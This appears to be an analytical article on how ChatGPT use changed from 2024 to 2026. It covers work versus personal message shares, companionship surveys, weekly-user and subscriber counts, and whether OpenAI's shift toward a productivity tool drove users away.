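No researcher saw the messages, according to a summary by Harvard D3, a Harvard research institute. OpenAI's model GPT-5 sorted them. David Deming, one of the economists, described the method in his newsletter, Forklightning. The model classified one message at a time but could use the ten before it as context, since a message like "make it shorter" means little on its own. It labeled each message by whether it was for work, which of 24 topics it belonged to and what the user wanted from it. The team checked the method against human judgements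 of another set of conversations. The model had no information about users' occupations, so when teachers wrote quizzes, it may have mistaken some of them for parents.

In June 2024 people sent about as many messages for work as for other purposes. Over the next year work messages grew 3.4-fold and non-work messages eightfold, bringing the non-work share to 73%. Practical guidance, which includes how-to advice, tutoring, ideas and questions about health, made up 28.3% of the messages sampled. Writing made up 28.1% and seeking information 21.3%. Computer programming made up only 4.2%, and relationships and personal reflection 1.9%.

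According to Deming's newsletter, more than two-thirds of the growth in private use came from people who already had accounts. They had started with a mixture of uses, and the private ones grew faster the longer they stayed. This is a problem for Fidji Simo's plan to convert ChatGPT's customers into high-compute users, since those customers were moving toward private use instead.

OpenAI now publishes similar figures regularly. The October 2026 edition classifies a million messages a month, again from adults on personal plans. Rijo (2026) went through all of that edition's spreadsheets in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*.

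| Share of messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Related to work (any topic) | 51.6% | 32.2% |

The remaining 37% of messages in September were requests for information, self-expression and messages that fit no other category. The share of messages sent by people aged 18 to 24 fell from 39.3% in July 2024 to 30.6% in September 2026, while the share sent by people over 65 tripled to 2.7%.

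These figures can't be compared directly with those in the 2025 study, because OpenAI has since enlarged the sample and recalculated the earlier months (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*). The difference between the study's 73% private use in mid-2025 and the new series' 67.8% in September 2026 therefore doesn't show a return to work use after the productivity shift. In the new series, work use fell by 19 percentage points over 27 months. Most of that period came before March 2026, and the two endpoints don't show whether the fall slowed afterwards.

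Work messages had begun to decline long before the shift. In February, Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reported that they fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025. The balance between work and personal use followed the same trend in the first quarter of 2026, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026).

Some of the work may have moved to products that these figures don't cover. OpenAI leaves out Codex and its Enterprise customers, and it thinks technical work is moving to coding agents. If a programmer moves her coding to Codex but still asks ChatGPT about dinner, the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work goes up, even though she uses OpenAI's products for work as much as before. OpenAI doesn't say on its *Signals individual data* page (2026) whether it counts the tasks people give to the Work agent.

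The figures are still a good guide to the users critics worried about. In September, about three-quarters of messages on the free plan and 57.6% of those on the cheap Go plan were personal. An app designed mainly for offices would not suit most of what these people use ChatGPT for.

### A letter to the landlord

OpenAI sorts messages by what the user wants. "Asking" means seeking information or clarification, "doing" means having ChatGPT produce something or carry out a task, and "expressing" means sharing views or feelings without wanting either. These categories are separate from whether a message is for work, as some invented examples show.

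| What the user types | Work or private | Type |
|---|---|---|
| A request for a letter to the landlord about a broken boiler | Private | Doing |
| A question about how to bleed a radiator | Private | Asking |
| A request to tidy up a report for a manager | Work | Doing |
| A question about which of two suppliers is the safer choice | Work | Asking |
| A remark about having had an awful day | Private | Expressing |

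The letter to the landlord is both private and productive, as are many other messages. In mid-2025, writing made up about 24% of all messages. Work messages were 27% of the total and about 40% of them were writing, so writing for work was about 11% of all messages. The other 13%, slightly more than half of all writing, was private. Some of it was fiction, but much of the rest must have been letters, applications and messages to relatives. Thibault Sottiaux's examples of a family trip and a trigonometry app therefore reflected a real demand for help with private tasks, and were not just a way to make office software more appealing.

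Work use can also be conversational. Americans use ChatGPT at work most for making decisions and solving problems, which account for 21.6% of their work messages, according to *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026). Requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year, while computer tasks fell to 6.7%. Someone choosing a supplier talks the decision through much as someone deciding whether to move house does, so a worse chatbot would be less useful to both.

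A productivity tool and a general chatbot have more in common than the slogans imply, but an agent is still built for doing rather than asking. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), published in August, reports that people are more than twice as likely to want something done at work as outside it, where asking is still the largest category. The article compares work and private life in the same period, although its title suggests a change over time. Over the year to July 2025, asking had instead grown from half of all messages to 52%, while doing declined.

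Images are the clearest case of people doing more with ChatGPT. The share of messages about images and other media rose to 7.8% in the second quarter, after OpenAI released Images 2.0, and to 8.8% in September. By November people were making 1.5 billion images a week, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), which summarises an interview with Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT as a consumer product. They made them largely in ordinary chat, without an agent.

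Fry also said that 250 million people a week used ChatGPT by voice, about one in five of its users. That number includes people who only dictated their messages instead of typing them.

### Talking for its own sake

The 1.9% for relationships and personal reflection seems to settle how much people use ChatGPT as a confidant. Deming cites it to dispute a Harvard Business Review article that named therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. That article relied on online forums, where people are more likely to write about a chatbot that helped them through a personal crisis than about one that corrected their punctuation.

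A small share of messages can still come from a large share of users. If everyone sends 50 messages a month and one of them is about a quarrel with a sister, only 2% of messages are personal, but a survey would find that 100% of users had confided in the chatbot. Deming reports more than 260 million messages a day about learning, which were 10.2% of the total, so the 1.9% about relationships and personal reflection came to nearly 50 million a day.

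Surveys that count people give much higher figures. In November, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported on a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. The study covers AI in general, not only ChatGPT, and the 68% includes anyone who has asked for advice even once.

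Young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than others, but the researchers could not tell whether loneliness led them to AI or AI affected their social lives. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. In most countries, users of AI companions were more likely to give the relationship a medium rating than a high or a low one. In the United States, Britain and Canada, nearly half of young people had used AI only a few times or not at all in the past month.

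Figures for adults depend heavily on the question asked. *AI as a secret confidant* (O'Sullivan, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that 10% of American adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for company. Among those under 30, 20% used them for emotional support or advice. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) uses a broader category, significant emotional or social use, and puts it at 27% of American adults who use the internet.

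For the productivity shift, the difference between the share of messages that are personal and the share of people who send them matters more than the exact percentages. Someone may keep the app because of an occasional conversation about a divorce, even if their other 49 messages that month are about recipes. A company that looks only at message counts could wrongly conclude that hardly anyone needs ChatGPT for personal talk.

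### Weekly users since February

OpenAI's count of weekly users grew by about a third in nine months, which suggests that the shift did not drive people away in large numbers. OpenAI publishes the count irregularly and in round figures, so the monthly gains below are rough.

| Date | Weekly users | Average gain per month since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 700 million | |
| Late February 2026 | More than 900 million | About 30 million |
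| End of July 2026 | 1 billion | About 20 million |
| 29 September 2026 | 1.2 billion | About 100 million |
| 2 December 2026 | 1.2 billion | Too small to see after rounding |

*OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) cited internal data on 30 July that put ChatGPT just short of a billion weekly users. The next day OpenAI announced more than a billion active users, according to *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (ПРАЙМ, 2026) put weekly users at 1.2 billion in September, a figure OpenAI repeated in November and December.

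ChatGPT gained 100 million weekly users in the five months to July and 200 million in the next two. Those two months came right after people complained about lost chats in the rebuilt desktop app, so the complaints can't have led to a mass departure. That pace of growth did not continue. The number still rounded to 1.2 billion in December, although rounding could hide a gain or loss of tens of millions.

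Over the whole period, ChatGPT's growth looks much like it did before the shift. Between mid-2025 and February 2026, it gained nearly 30 million weekly users a month. At that pace it would have had about 1.16 billion in early December, and the difference from 1.2 billion is too small to mean anything.

OpenAI probably also counts some people more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* reports that OpenAI acknowledges in its own study that people with several accounts, devices or cookies (small files that websites use to recognise a browser) can appear as several users. This makes 1.2 billion an unreliable estimate of how many people use ChatGPT. Double counting affects the growth since February less, because February's figure presumably had the same fault, unless more people have since begun using ChatGPT without signing in.

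The number of weekly users is also a poor measure of loyalty. It would rise by 300 million if 400 million people arrived and 100 million left, just as it would if 300 million arrived and nobody left. A person who used to talk to ChatGPT every evening and now opens it once a week to check a train time still counts as one weekly user.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users sent 50% more ChatGPT messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. They had also tried twice as many kinds of task, though that figure is a running total, so it can only go up. The data cover accounts created since October 2025 and end in May 2026, so they include the first weeks of the shift but exclude the new app and people who had used ChatGPT for years.

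### More people paying

On 2 December OpenAI announced that it had more than 100 million paying subscribers. It was also extending its dots agents to Plus users worldwide. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, warns against comparing the total with February's 50 million, because only the new figure includes business subscriptions.

DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* reports that OpenAI also announced 9 million paying business users in February. Including them makes the comparison fairer. The number of paying users then rose from about 59 million to 100 million, or about 70%, roughly twice as fast as the number of weekly users. The share of weekly users who paid rose from about one in 15 in February to about one in 12 in December.

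This is the best evidence that Simo's conversion plan worked. People who had used ChatGPT for free started paying, or their employers did. But OpenAI hasn't published how the 100 million divides between individuals and businesses, so individual subscriptions could have grown by 40 million or hardly at all. The total also doesn't distinguish people who subscribe for longer voice conversations from those who want an agent to do their accounts. Dots can't have been a major cause of the growth, because OpenAI announced the total in the same week that most subscribers got them.

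Most of the growth was still on the free version. ChatGPT added about 300 million weekly users but only about 40 million paying ones. Free users could not use the Work agent on the web or their phones, so probably few of the new users came for it.

### Claude's week at the top

At the end of February 2026, Anthropic's Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. This happened about two weeks before Simo warned staff about side quests, so her warning did not cause it, even though it looks like the departure the critics predicted. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI then made its own agreement with the Pentagon, and some users called for a boycott of ChatGPT. OpenAI had also begun showing adverts in February.

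Some people undoubtedly switched to Claude in those days. But an app-store ranking measures an app's current installs, not how many people use it, and people can try Claude without deleting ChatGPT. An established app can also fall behind in downloads because most people who want it already have it.

ChatGPT's market share had been shrinking for longer than that. In early February, Fortune (2026) published estimates by Apptopia, a firm that tracks mobile apps. ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market had fallen from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% about a year later, while Google Gemini's had risen from 14.7% to 25.2%. ChatGPT gained users during this time but lost share because its rivals grew faster.

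These figures are a poor test of the shift because they all predate it. ChatGPT's share was already falling when OpenAI's priority was to improve the chatbot, so a continued fall after March would not by itself be evidence against the productivity tool.

### What else moved the numbers

The burst of growth in August and September has several possible causes besides the shift. OpenAI had released a much better voice model in July and removed the limit on text chats for free users in August. Students also went back to school. Tutoring and teaching were about a tenth of messages in the 2025 study, and Deming notes that their share rises and falls with the school year. The end of July is probably a low point, so almost any September figure would look high by comparison.

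The merger of Codex into the ChatGPT app explains little of it. Codex had 20 million users in August, so even if all of them were new to ChatGPT's count, they would make up only a tenth of the 200 million.

Two of the most likely causes of the growth, the voice model and the free chats, were improvements to conversation. If they brought in many of the new users, the growth is evidence that OpenAI benefited from improving the chatbot, but only weak evidence that the shift itself helped. If money from businesses helped pay for the free chats, though, the shift deserves some of the credit. The user totals can't show which explanation is right, and there is no ChatGPT that went through 2026 without the shift to compare against.

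OpenAI could have estimated better than anyone else whether the change drove people away, by leaving a random sample of users on the old app and comparing how often they and everyone else came back. It doesn't seem to have published such a comparison. The November test of the merged Chat and Work tabs might have allowed one, but it included only Pro subscribers, who are the least likely to resemble people who use ChatGPT for household questions.
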